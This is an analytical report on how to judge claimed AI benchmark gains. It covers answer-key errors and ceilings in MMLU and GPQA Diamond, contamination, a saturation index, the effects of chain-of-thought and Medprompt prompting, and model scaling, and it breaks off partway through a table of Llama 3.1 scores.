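The effect is larger when models make few real mistakes, because the faulty questions then cause most of the difference between their scores. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original questions and second after other researchers removed the invalid ones.

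Truong and colleagues also propose a less laborious way to find faulty questions. If a test measures a single ability, models with high total scores should do better on every question than models with low ones. A question that weaker models tend to get right and stronger models tend to get wrong is suspect, and experts can check the most suspicious questions first. However, a test with 57 subjects probably doesn't measure a single ability, so a flagged question may just test an unusual skill.

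Stanford HAI reports "invalid question rates" for this method, from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K. These figures are Precision@50, the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that experts confirmed as invalid, not error rates for the whole benchmark. The rate for the whole of GSM8K is much lower, at 9% (88 of 997 questions), according to the human labels that Truong and colleagues used as their reference.

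### The score a perfect model would get

A model that knew every answer would still score below 100% on MMLU. The breakdown of faults by Gema and colleagues allows an estimate of how far below, given some assumptions about what such a model would do:

- If a question has several right answers, the model picks one of two, and the key agrees half of the time.
- If no option is right, the model picks at random and the key agrees a quarter of the time.
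- If the key is wrong, the model picks the true answer and loses the point.

For unclear questions, the low estimate assumes the model guesses at random, and the high estimate assumes it always works out what the question's writer meant.

| Kind of question | Share of MMLU | Points earned, low estimate | Points earned, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 93.51% | 93.51 | 93.51 |
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | 0.73 | 2.91 |
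| Several right answers | 1.54% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| No right answer | 0.62% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 95.2 | 97.3 |

The ceiling of MMLU is therefore around 95% to 97%, and sampling error in the fault rate could move it by a little under a point. The best score in the October 2026 test by Li and colleagues was 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A perfect model would lose between 2.7 and 4.8 points, so about half to nearly nine tenths of the 5.6 points that Gemini 3.8 Flash lost may be impossible to recover with more knowledge.

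A gain looks larger when the assumed ceiling is lower. Going from 90% to 93% closes 30% of the remaining gap if the ceiling is 100%, 41% if it is 97.3%, and 58% if it is 95.2%. These figures show how little room is left, but they depend too much on the assumed ceiling to be useful for comparing models.

A score above the ceiling suggests that a model agrees with the key where the key is wrong or arbitrary. Three more points for Gemini 3.8 Flash would bring it to 97.4%, just above the high estimate. A model with such a score may have memorised the test, or the mistakes in the key may be predictable. If the writer of a question relied on a common misconception, a model that shares it, or can guess that the writer held it, will give the answer in the key. In either case the extra points don't show that the model knows more about the subject.

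### Known faults in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond

Gema and colleagues note that some of MMLU's errors remain in MMLU-Pro, despite the expert review. Before that review, a filter removed the MMLU questions that most small models could answer. This probably raised the share of faulty questions, because models usually miss a question whose answer key is wrong. If every faulty question had passed the filter, they would have made up about 11% of the 8,051 questions that remained, compared with 6.49% of MMLU. The experts then removed an unknown share of the faulty questions.

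Errors can spread further when researchers build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found MMLU-Pro's answer-key errors repeated in later benchmarks, sometimes across many variants of one question, because the makers of those benchmarks had assumed the original answers were correct. Similar scores on two related benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

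In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts marked 7 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writer's answer. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt. The answer key may still be right on some of them, but if it is wrong on all seven, a model that answered every question correctly would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%.

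The highest GPQA Diamond score that Artificial Analysis reports, 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, is almost exactly at that level. A three-point gain would mean about 197 right answers out of 198, which is possible only if the model gives the disputed answer on at least five or six of the seven questions. Such a gain would mostly reflect the model's agreement with those disputed answers.

### Contamination

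Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions or answers. MMLU is especially exposed to it because many of its questions and answers were on the web before the benchmark existed.

If a model would score *p* without contamination and has memorised the answers to a random share *m* of the questions, its score rises by *m*(1 − *p*), since memorising helps only where it would otherwise have been wrong. To gain three points this way, a model at 60% has to have memorised 7.5% of the test, and a model at 90% has to have memorised 30%, which are also the shares of errors removed. Random leakage is therefore a less likely explanation for a gain near the top of the scale. But if the leaked questions are mostly hard ones, far fewer are needed. On GPQA Diamond, six leaked answers are enough for a three-point gain if the model would otherwise have missed all six.

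The strongest evidence that contamination can matter comes from deliberate tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Schaeffer showed that a model trained directly on a test set can score almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues found that including benchmark examples in the training data substantially raises the score. Balloccu and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples. That figure does not measure how many points the models gained as a result.

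Another way to test for memorisation is to alter the questions. Deng and colleagues removed parts of real test questions and asked models to fill them in. According to Akhtar and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude did this more accurately than reasoning alone would allow, which suggests that they had seen the originals. Chandak and colleagues found that models can learn to pick the right answer on some multiple-choice tests from the options alone. This need not be contamination, since the wording of the options can give the answer away, but it also raises scores without any knowledge of the subject.

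Shuffling the options is a weaker test because it can detect only memorised answer letters, and a model that remembers the text of the right option would still pass. When Song and colleagues shuffled the options for six current models, total scores changed by about as much as chance would predict, so those models were evidently not relying on remembered letters.

Gema and colleagues found that models usually scored lower on MMLU's faulty questions than on sound ones, but did as well or better on the faulty ones in professional law and formal logic. They suggest that the models had memorised these questions, since models should not otherwise be able to match a faulty answer key. However, most of the faulty questions in these two subjects (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in formal logic) have several right answers, including the marked one, so a model that knows the subject has a good chance of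 choosing the marked answer.

The 107 questions in MMLU-Redux whose marked answer is wrong would give a cleaner test for contamination. A model that knows the subject should rarely choose the marked answer, while one that has memorised the key should choose it often. A shared misconception can also lead a model to the marked answer, so a high rate of agreement is a reason to investigate further but does not prove contamination. Anyone with a model's answers to MMLU can run the test with very little work.

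Outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular model is contaminated, because developers rarely publish their training data. In 2025, critics argued that Meta's Llama 4 may have been trained on benchmark test data, a claim Meta disputed, according to Stanford HAI. Keeping a test private does not seem to fully solve the problem. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones, though with so few private benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from privacy.

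### A saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with a number between 0 and 1. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but not close to the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, because better models might still score higher.

They calculate the index for a benchmark with *n* questions in five steps:

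1. Take the scores of the five best models, from *s*₁ for the best to *s*₅ for the fifth.
2. Replace the number of questions with its square root, *n*ₑ = √*n*.
3. Estimate the standard error of the difference between first and fifth place as SE = √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n*ₑ + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*n*ₑ).
4. Divide the actual difference by this error, *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE.
5. Calculate the index as *S* = exp(−*R*²).

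If the top five models have the same score, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As their scores spread out, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

The example is MATH-500, a competition mathematics test on which the best score is 99.2% and the fifth best is 98.2%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. Dividing the 1.0-point gap by the standard error gives an *R* of 0.30, and the index is exp(−0.09), or 0.92.

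Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these were at 0.9 or above. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Multiple-choice and other closed formats were no more saturated than open-ended ones. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were also older.

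#### The square root

The second step has a large effect on the results. Akhtar and colleagues introduced it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to dominate. But a large benchmark measures accuracy more precisely than a small one, and the square root removes most of that advantage.

The index uses the square root of the number of questions, so MMLU's 14,079 questions count as about 119. For five models near 90%, the standard error of the difference between two scores is √(2 × 0.09/119), or 3.9 points. The models count as statistically alike if first and fifth place are less than 1.96 × 3.9, or about 7.6 points, apart. With all 14,079 questions, the ordinary formula for sampling error gives a threshold of 0.7 points for an unpaired comparison.

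This can reverse the verdict. If the top five models are 2.3 points apart, using the square root gives an index of 0.7, which indicates high saturation. Using the full number of questions gives an *R* of about 6.5 and an index of practically zero. A 2.3-point gap over 14,079 questions is far larger than sampling error would produce.

A threshold above 0.7 points has some merit, since allowing for prompt sensitivity can raise the smallest significant difference to about 2.8 points. A threshold of 7.6 points would require much more noise than studies of prompts have found on MMLU.

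Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their index depends on the choices they made in defining it. When they replaced the square root with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the formula.

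The finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated is also partly a result of the formula, which includes the number of questions. For any given set of unequal scores, a larger test has a lower index.

The formula also leaves out the second condition. The index treats the highest observed score as the ceiling, so the best model always appears to have reached it. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks more like stagnation than a solved test. Judging how much room is left therefore requires the scores as well as the index.

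#### The index on GPQA Diamond

The square root matters less to the conclusion on a small test, because the ordinary formula also gives a large error. The study lists GPQA Diamond as having 564 questions, although it has 198, and reports five top scores between 82.9% and 87.7%. The index is 0.80 with these figures and 0.88 with the correct number of questions, so saturation is high either way.

Scores have since risen and drawn closer together. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists the five best models of September 2026 at between 93.9% and 95.5% on its *GPQA Diamond* results page, a gap of 1.5 points, or three questions. The index is 0.97 with the square root and 0.64 with the full number of questions. Although 0.64 is only moderate, the gap is well within sampling error, because even a paired comparison on 198 questions could detect only about three points at that level. With either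 formula, GPQA Diamond can no longer rank the leading models.

### Benchmarks that evaluators have dropped

Organisations that test models have been reaching the same conclusion. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's index, which averages several benchmarks, dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (coding). By then Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, and two models had passed 96% on AIME 2025. The company kept GPQA Diamond in that version but has since moved it to its list of legacy evaluations.

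Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models, citing saturation. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and says the same of many classic reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding. It attributes this to their use of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take a human expert a few hours at most. It recommends that new benchmarks drop at least one of these features or set tasks that human experts can't yet do.

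Developers stopped reporting MMLU for their strongest models earlier, and with less fanfare. These benchmarks all failed gradually, and the dates when evaluators dropped them partly reflect how long it takes to build a replacement.

A benchmark that is saturated for the best models can still be useful for weaker ones. The 138 entries on Vals AI's leaderboard range from 27.0% to 95.5%, and the versions of GPT-4o score between 50% and 54%. If a new prompt raises such a model from 52% to 55%, the model is still about 40 points below the top entry. The small number of questions makes that gain uncertain, but the ceiling doesn't. Even on the full MMLU, a small open model that goes from 60% to 63% is more than 30 points below the ceiling, and faulty questions explain very little of its remaining errors. For a model at 93%, the first thing to check is which questions produced the gain. If experts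 have marked many of them as faulty, the gain is weak evidence of what the model knows.

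## Compare the gain with what structured prompting usually adds

In most tests, structured prompting adds about five points to the score of a large model that doesn't reason unless asked, and changes a reasoning model's score by between −3 and +3 points. A three-point gain from a new prompt would be ordinary for GPT-4o and near the top of the range for o3-mini. The gain varies a lot between benchmarks, and most of it usually comes from letting the model write out its reasoning.

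### Medprompt

Medprompt is the best-known structured prompting method from before reasoning models. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether prompting alone could bring GPT-4 level with Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra medical training. Their main test was MedQA, which has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination.

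Medprompt needs a pool of training questions that are not in the test. It prepares the pool once:

1. An embedding model converts each training question into a list of numbers, so that questions about similar things get similar lists.
2. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning on each question and picks an answer.
3. If the answer is right, Medprompt stores the question together with GPT-4's reasoning. If it is wrong, Medprompt discards the question.

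It then does the following for every test question:

4. It finds the five stored questions whose lists of numbers are closest to that of the test question.
5. It places these five, with their reasoning, ahead of the test question as worked examples.
6. It shuffles the answer options and has GPT-4 reason its way to an answer. It does this five times, with a new order each time.
7. It takes the most common of the five answers.

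Shuffling the options makes the vote more useful because it tends to cancel out position bias. If GPT-4 is unsure and slightly favours whichever option is at B, five answers with the options in the same order would all share that bias, whereas five different orders would spread it across different options.

Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* gives the MedQA score after each part was added.

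| Version of the prompt | MedQA score | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 81.7% | |
| With random worked examples | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| With reasoning in the examples | 87.3% | 3.4 |
| With similar examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| With a vote over shuffled options | 90.2% | 1.8 |

The total gain of 8.5 points removes 46% of the errors and is far larger than sampling error. The gains from individual steps are less certain. By Wang's rule, the smallest significant difference on 1,273 questions at this level is about 1.8 points, so the gain from switching from random to similar examples could be due to chance. The gain credited to each part also depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts. Nori and colleagues note that a fairer method would average each part's contribution over all possible orders, which would take many more runs.

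The examples worked better with GPT-4's own reasoning than with reasoning written by clinicians. With five fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own explanations and 83.8% with the clinicians'. GPT-4's explanations were longer and went in smaller steps. The check in step 3 can miss faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer, but it evidently removed enough bad examples.

The researchers also set aside 20% of each benchmark and did not look at it until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these questions and 90.6% on the rest, so the gain did not come from fitting the prompt to questions the researchers had already seen.

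On six non-medical MMLU subjects and two sets of nursing questions, Medprompt scored an average of 7.3 points higher than a prompt with only the question. On the full MMLU, the five-call version gained only 2.7 points over GPT-4's published score. The gain was smaller partly because the prompt for the published score already included five worked examples, which had added 2.2 points on MedQA.

### Six models, seven benchmarks and five prompts

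Medprompt's results come from one model. Aali and colleagues, in a study first posted in November 2025 and revised since, compared five ways of prompting six models:

- Plain prompt: HELM's usual instruction, with no examples and no request to reason. This was the baseline.
- Template only: the same instruction in the layout of DSPy, a programming framework for prompts.
- Chain-of-thought: the same layout with a request to reason step by step.
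- Two optimisers: the automatic searches described at the start, one for worked examples alone and one for examples and instructions together. Both also request reasoning.

Four of the seven benchmarks were multiple-choice: a 1,000-question sample of MMLU-Pro, 446 GPQA questions, and the medical exams HeadQA and MedBullets. The others were GSM8K, MedCalc-Bench (calculating a value from a patient's notes) and Medec (finding errors in clinical text). The table shows each model's average over all seven.

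| Model | Plain prompt | Template only | Chain-of-thought | Best of the methods | Gain from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
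| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 60.4% | 12.6 |

The best prompt added 6 points on average, or 4.8 without Qwen3 4B, by far the smallest model.

Nearly all of the gain came from chain-of-thought. The six models averaged 60.5% with the plain prompt, 61.4% with the template and 66.2% with chain-of-thought. The two optimisers averaged 66.3%. In a separate check on MedCalc-Bench, the researchers removed only the request to reason from the prompt. GPT-4o's average fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, and Qwen3 4B's from 21.7% to 8.7%.

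The optimisers' average hides some large effects in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, the search for examples raised GPT-4o from 67.6% with chain-of-thought to 71.1%. The search for examples and instructions lowered Llama 3.3 70B from 68.5% to 56.5%, well below its score with the plain prompt. The MMLU-Pro setup provided only 35 training questions and 35 validation questions. At 65% accuracy, the standard error on 35 questions is 8 points, so a search among a dozen or more candidates will largely pick those that scored well by luck. A third optimiser, GEPA, beat plain chain-of-thought for two of the six models on MMLU-Pro and did worse for the other four. On GSM8K, HeadQA and MedCalc-Bench, the optimisers had between 2,391 and 9,047 training questions and 100 validation questions, but their average scores were still within a point of chain-of-thought alone, so scarce data is not the whole reason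 that they added so little.

#### Gains by benchmark

The gain from a prompt depended heavily on the benchmark. The table shows published scores on the four multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over the six models. The last column uses each model's best method for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Average with plain prompt | Gain from chain-of-thought | Gain from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (446 questions) | 48.0% | 9.5 | 11.1 |
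| MedBullets | 63.8% | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) | 65.2% | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| HeadQA | 86.9% | 1.3 | 1.9 |

HeadQA is the closest of the four to MMLU, since most models already do well on it and many of its questions test recall. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score on it by 0.1 points. The last column is always higher than the one before it, but much of the difference may be bias from using the test questions themselves to pick the best of several prompts.

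The large gains on GPQA come partly from format. Switching to the template, without asking for reasoning, raised o3-mini from 57.6% to 66.6% and Llama 3.3 70B from 40.4% to 55.8%. The plain prompt seems to have suited these two models badly, and replacing it accounts for most of their gains. That part of the improvement is little evidence of how much reasoning helps on graduate-level science.

Aali and colleagues may understate the effect of reasoning on MMLU-Pro. They found that chain-of-thought added 5.4 points to GPT-4o's score, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured a gain of 19.1 points with the same model and benchmark. Aali and colleagues limited replies to fewer than 200 tokens, which leaves room for only a short chain of reasoning. The two studies also used different baselines and worked examples.

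#### Did the rankings change?

When each model used its best prompt instead of the plain one, the order of the six models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the top two models with the plain prompt were o3-mini at 77.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 76.3%, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with the best prompts.

The leads of 0.8 and 2.2 points are not statistically significant. The study reports an interval of about 3 points on either side of each score, and even a paired test on 1,000 questions would need a difference of about 2.6 points to show significance. The second comparison also uses a different prompt for each model, Claude's best and o3-mini's best, and the researchers identified both after seeing the results.

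When both models got the same prompt, o3-mini led by 0.8 and 0.7 points with the two prompts that don't request reasoning, and Claude led by 3.5, 3.6 and 4.5 points with the three that do. Claude's leads are large enough to be significant in a paired test, but all three come from the same 1,000 questions, so they don't confirm one another. The lead probably changes because o3-mini reasons whatever the prompt, while Claude, which ran without its reasoning mode, needed to be asked.

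GPT-4o also overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K, going from 2.9 points behind to 6.5 points ahead, a change far larger than sampling error. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude went from 13 points behind o3-mini to 0.6 points ahead. The gap did close, but a 0.6-point lead is too small to show which model is better. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, o3-mini stayed first and Qwen3 4B stayed last.

Aali and colleagues tested significance on about 32,000 pairs of answers, pooled across every question and model. The result is strong evidence that reasoning prompts help on average, but it doesn't establish how much any one model gains on any one benchmark. Each optimiser also ran only once, so the published intervals don't account for how much results would vary between runs.

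### Chain-of-thought on GPQA Diamond

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), the Wharton School researchers who had tested polite and commanding prompts, also measured chain-of-thought prompting on GPQA Diamond in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They asked eight models each of the 198 questions 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation, and another told it to think step by step.

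Among the five models without built-in reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, at 13.5 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.7. GPT-4o mini gained 4.4 points, which was not significant. The three reasoning models changed little, with o3-mini gaining 2.9 points, o4-mini gaining 3.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 3.3.

When the researchers counted a question as solved only if all 25 answers were right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gained 10.1 points, but Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 13.1. A prompt that makes a model reason can raise its average but lower this stricter score, because reasoning helps on hard questions and causes occasional mistakes on easy ones. If a model always answers a question correctly without reasoning but is right 98% of the time with it, its average on that question falls by only 2 points, while its chance of getting all 25 answers right falls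 from 100% to 60%.

The gains also depend on the instruction to answer directly. In a third condition, the researchers gave no instruction and dropped their usual format requirement, and many models reasoned briefly without being asked. A user who would not have told the model to answer directly would therefore gain less than the headline figures.

The same group found even less benefit from telling a model that it is an expert. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* summarises tests on six leading models, in which expert personas did not make answers more accurate in the vast majority of cases. The tests used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton in *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that personas matter less now than when language models first came out.

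### Smaller gains in newer models

According to Ku, reasoning has gradually moved from the prompt into the model as reasoning models have developed. If that is right, structured prompting should add less to newer models.

Nori, Usuyama and colleagues at Microsoft (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, compared o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly available reasoning model, with GPT-4 using Medprompt, Microsoft's own prompting recipe, on medical benchmarks. With a minimal prompt, o1-preview scored 94.9% on MedQA, 4.7 points above GPT-4 with Medprompt. The paper's headline figure is 96.0%, which it lists as a result without examples in the prompt. That figure probably includes a vote over 15 answers, which adds 1.1 points to the 94.9% in the breakdown Microsoft published.

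The parts of Medprompt helped o1-preview less than they had helped GPT-4, and some lowered its score. Random worked examples had added 2.2 points to GPT-4's MedQA score, but they lowered o1-preview's by 1.4, and choosing similar examples increased the loss to 2.2. A vote over five answers added 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4. On six medical subjects from MMLU, where o1-preview started at 94.6%, nine prompting methods changed the score by between −1.1 and +0.7 points. None of these changes would be statistically significant on the roughly 1,100 questions in those subjects.

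One new kind of prompt helped on some tests. When the researchers told o1-preview to take its time, it used more reasoning tokens than when they told it to be quick, and its score rose by 0.8 points on MedQA and 1.4 on a Japanese medical exam but fell by 0.2 on the MMLU subjects.

#### Worked examples that lower the score

Worked examples can also hurt smaller models with specialised training. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found this on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They tested Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model that Mistral trained for mathematics, and two general models of similar size.

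| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Worked examples from the dataset (best result) | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Worked examples the model wrote itself (best result) | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Llama, which often gave an answer before reasoning, gained 14 points from a request to think step by step. The other two already reasoned on their own and gained 2.3 points each. Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples force the model to imitate an unfamiliar style, which distracts it from the problem. The better results with examples the models wrote themselves fit that explanation, as does the choice of GPT-4's own reasoning for Medprompt.

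The study matters for judging claimed gains because model developers often use human-written worked examples as the standard baseline. Suppose a new prompting method brings Mathstral to 86.1%. That is 11.9 points above its best result with dataset examples, but only 2.3 points above its result with the problem alone. When a paper reports a double-digit gain from a prompt, it helps to check whether the baseline prompt lowered the model's score.

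#### Different trends in different model families

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models from three families on 195 Python programming tasks. Two worked examples raised the number of tasks GPT-3.5 Turbo solved by about 8 on average, or 4.3 percentage points, but raised GPT-4o's by only 2, or 1.2 points. Alibaba's Qwen models showed the opposite trend. With the same kind of prompt, Qwen2 solved 4 fewer tasks and Qwen2.5 solved nearly 2 more. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the older Mistral model and slightly hurt the newer one.

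These changes are too small to support a firm conclusion. With 195 tasks and success rates around 40%, the standard error of a paired difference is about 3.5 points by Wang's rule, which is larger than most of the gains. The study also partly repeated earlier work, and its GPT-4o scores averaged 6.5 points lower than the original scores on the same tasks. An unexplained difference in setup therefore changed the scores more than the prompts did.

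The clearest claim of a reversal comes from a weaker study. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote a strict prompt that forbids the model from using common sense or outside knowledge. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with it and 93% with ordinary chain-of-thought. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the strict prompt and 96.4% with the ordinary one. The GPT-4o gap could easily be chance, while the GPT-5 gap is large enough to be statistically significant. However, Khan ran each prompt only once. The paper also gives a model identifier dated October 2024, months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced the second result.

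#### Evidence that prompts still help

Not every study finds that the gains are disappearing. *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) starts from three example questions of a given type, without answers. A model writes a strategy for each question, then combines them into one general instruction, which the model receives with every new question of that type.

On BIG-Bench Hard, this instruction beat ordinary chain-of-thought by an average of 3.6 points across 16 models without built-in reasoning. GPT-4o gained 3.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 7.1. The average gain was 2.0 points across four reasoning-model settings (o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash). The test used 25 questions from each of 23 tasks, so a single model's gain has to reach almost 3 points to be statistically significant, and most of the reasoning-model results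 are suggestive at best. On a second collection of tasks, the same four settings lost 0.7 points on average.

The baseline prompt here already asked the models to reason, so the gain comes from better instructions. It was largest on tasks that depend on understanding language, such as recognising sarcasm. For some models the gain on the sarcasm task was tens of points, which suggests that the original short description had not made the task clear.

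#### Where the gain went

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting may shrink because the baseline already includes reasoning. Ariel and colleagues tested whether more capable models gain more from chain-of-thought, using their 29 open models and MATH-500. When they forced direct answers, a model whose direct answers were 10 points more accurate gained about 11 points more from chain-of-thought. When they only requested direct answers, it gained about 0.3 points more. Strong models still benefit a great deal from reasoning, but many of them now reason without being prompted to.

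A one-point gain from a new prompt is therefore no guide to how much a reasoning model's score depends on reasoning.

### The cost of the gain

Asking a model to reason adds output tokens, worked examples add input tokens, and voting multiplies the cost of the whole call. Nori and colleagues priced several combinations of model and prompting method on MedQA in 2024. On the 1,273 questions, GPT-4o with worked examples scored 88% for about $5, GPT-4o with Medprompt scored 92% for about $50, and o1-preview with five votes scored 96% for about $500. Each four-point step is about 51 more right answers, which cost about 90 cents each in the first step and about $9 each in the second.

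A stronger model can reach a given score for less money than a cheaper model with structured prompting. In Microsoft's cost chart, Medprompt on the older GPT-4 Turbo cost around $200, while a single call per question to o1-preview cost around $100 and scored almost five points higher. Using five votes with o1-preview raised its cost to about $500 and added 0.7 points, or nine questions.

Aali and colleagues counted the tokens each method adds to a question. The template with a request to reason added 164 tokens, while the two optimisers added 1,741 and 1,816, mostly worked examples. Over the full MMLU test set, that comes to 2.3 million tokens for the template and about 25 million for each optimiser. At GPT-4o's 2024 price of $2.50 per million input tokens, the template's additions cost about $6 and each optimiser's cost more than $60, for almost the same average accuracy. Each optimisation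 run cost less than $10. These figures leave out most of the cost of reasoning because the study capped the length of replies.

In the GPQA Diamond tests by Meincke and colleagues, asking models without built-in reasoning to think step by step made them take 35% to 600% longer, or 5 to 15 seconds more per question. Reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, or 10 to 20 seconds more. Among them, o3-mini gained 2.9 points, or fewer than six questions out of 198. The delay may not matter to someone running a one-off test, but it probably will to someone answering millions of questions a day.

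Measuring gains against the wrong baseline can also lead a team to use chain-of-thought on the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that could use chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and picked those that seemed to gain most. When the team measured gains against forced answers but would run the other models with a simple request for the answer, its choice gained 13 points less per chosen model on MATH-500 than if it had used the simple request as the baseline. The best possible choice gained 56 points.

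### Typical gains by type of model and benchmark

A claimed gain well above the range in the matching row of the table may be real, or it may come from a weak baseline prompt. The rows for reasoning models are the most relevant to the flagship models of late 2026, several of which always reason. All the models in the table are older, so even these rows may overstate what a better prompt can now add.

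| Models tested | Benchmark | Change in the prompt | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MMLU | Reasoning instead of a direct answer | 1.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | MMLU | Medprompt (five calls) instead of five examples and a direct answer | 2.7 | Microsoft |
| Four larger models without built-in reasoning | HeadQA | Request to reason | 0.1 to 1.3 | Aali and colleagues |
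| The same four models | MMLU-Pro | Request to reason | 3.4 to 9.2 | Aali and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro | Reasoning instead of a direct answer | 19.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| Models without built-in reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Reasoning instead of a direct answer | 4.4 to 13.5 | Meincke and colleagues |
| 16 models without built-in reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | Better instructions on top of reasoning | 3.6 on average | Chen and colleagues |
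| Qwen3 4B (small) | HeadQA | Request to reason | 4.2 | Aali and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B (small) | MMLU-Pro | Request to reason | 21.3 | Aali and colleagues |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | Six medical MMLU subjects | Examples, votes or a tailored prompt | −1.1 to 0.7 | Microsoft |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | MMLU-Pro | Request to reason | −0.9 | Aali and colleagues |
| Three reasoning models | GPQA Diamond | Request to reason | −3.3 to 3.1 | Meincke and colleagues |
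| Two reasoning models, one at three effort levels | BIG-Bench Hard | Better instructions on top of reasoning | 2.0 on average | Chen and colleagues |

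## Compare the gain with what larger and newer models usually add

A larger model adds more points to a low score than to a high one. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised the MMLU score of Meta's Llama 2 by 23.7 points, but going from 70 to 405 billion raised that of Llama 3.1 by only 3.7. Gains from newer models also shrink as scores rise. By a rough conversion, a three-point gain equals about six weeks of progress among the leading models if it starts from 60%, and about four months if it starts from 90%.

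### Scores by model size

The clearest evidence on scaling comes from families of models that a developer releases together in several sizes, because they mostly share their training data and methods. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained each on about 15 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a version with ten times the parameters took about ten times the compute. Meta's model card, the fact sheet released with the models, gives these scores for the versions trained to follow instructions.

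| Parameters | MMLU (five examples, direct answer) | MMLU-Pro (five examples, written reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 69.4% | 48.3% |
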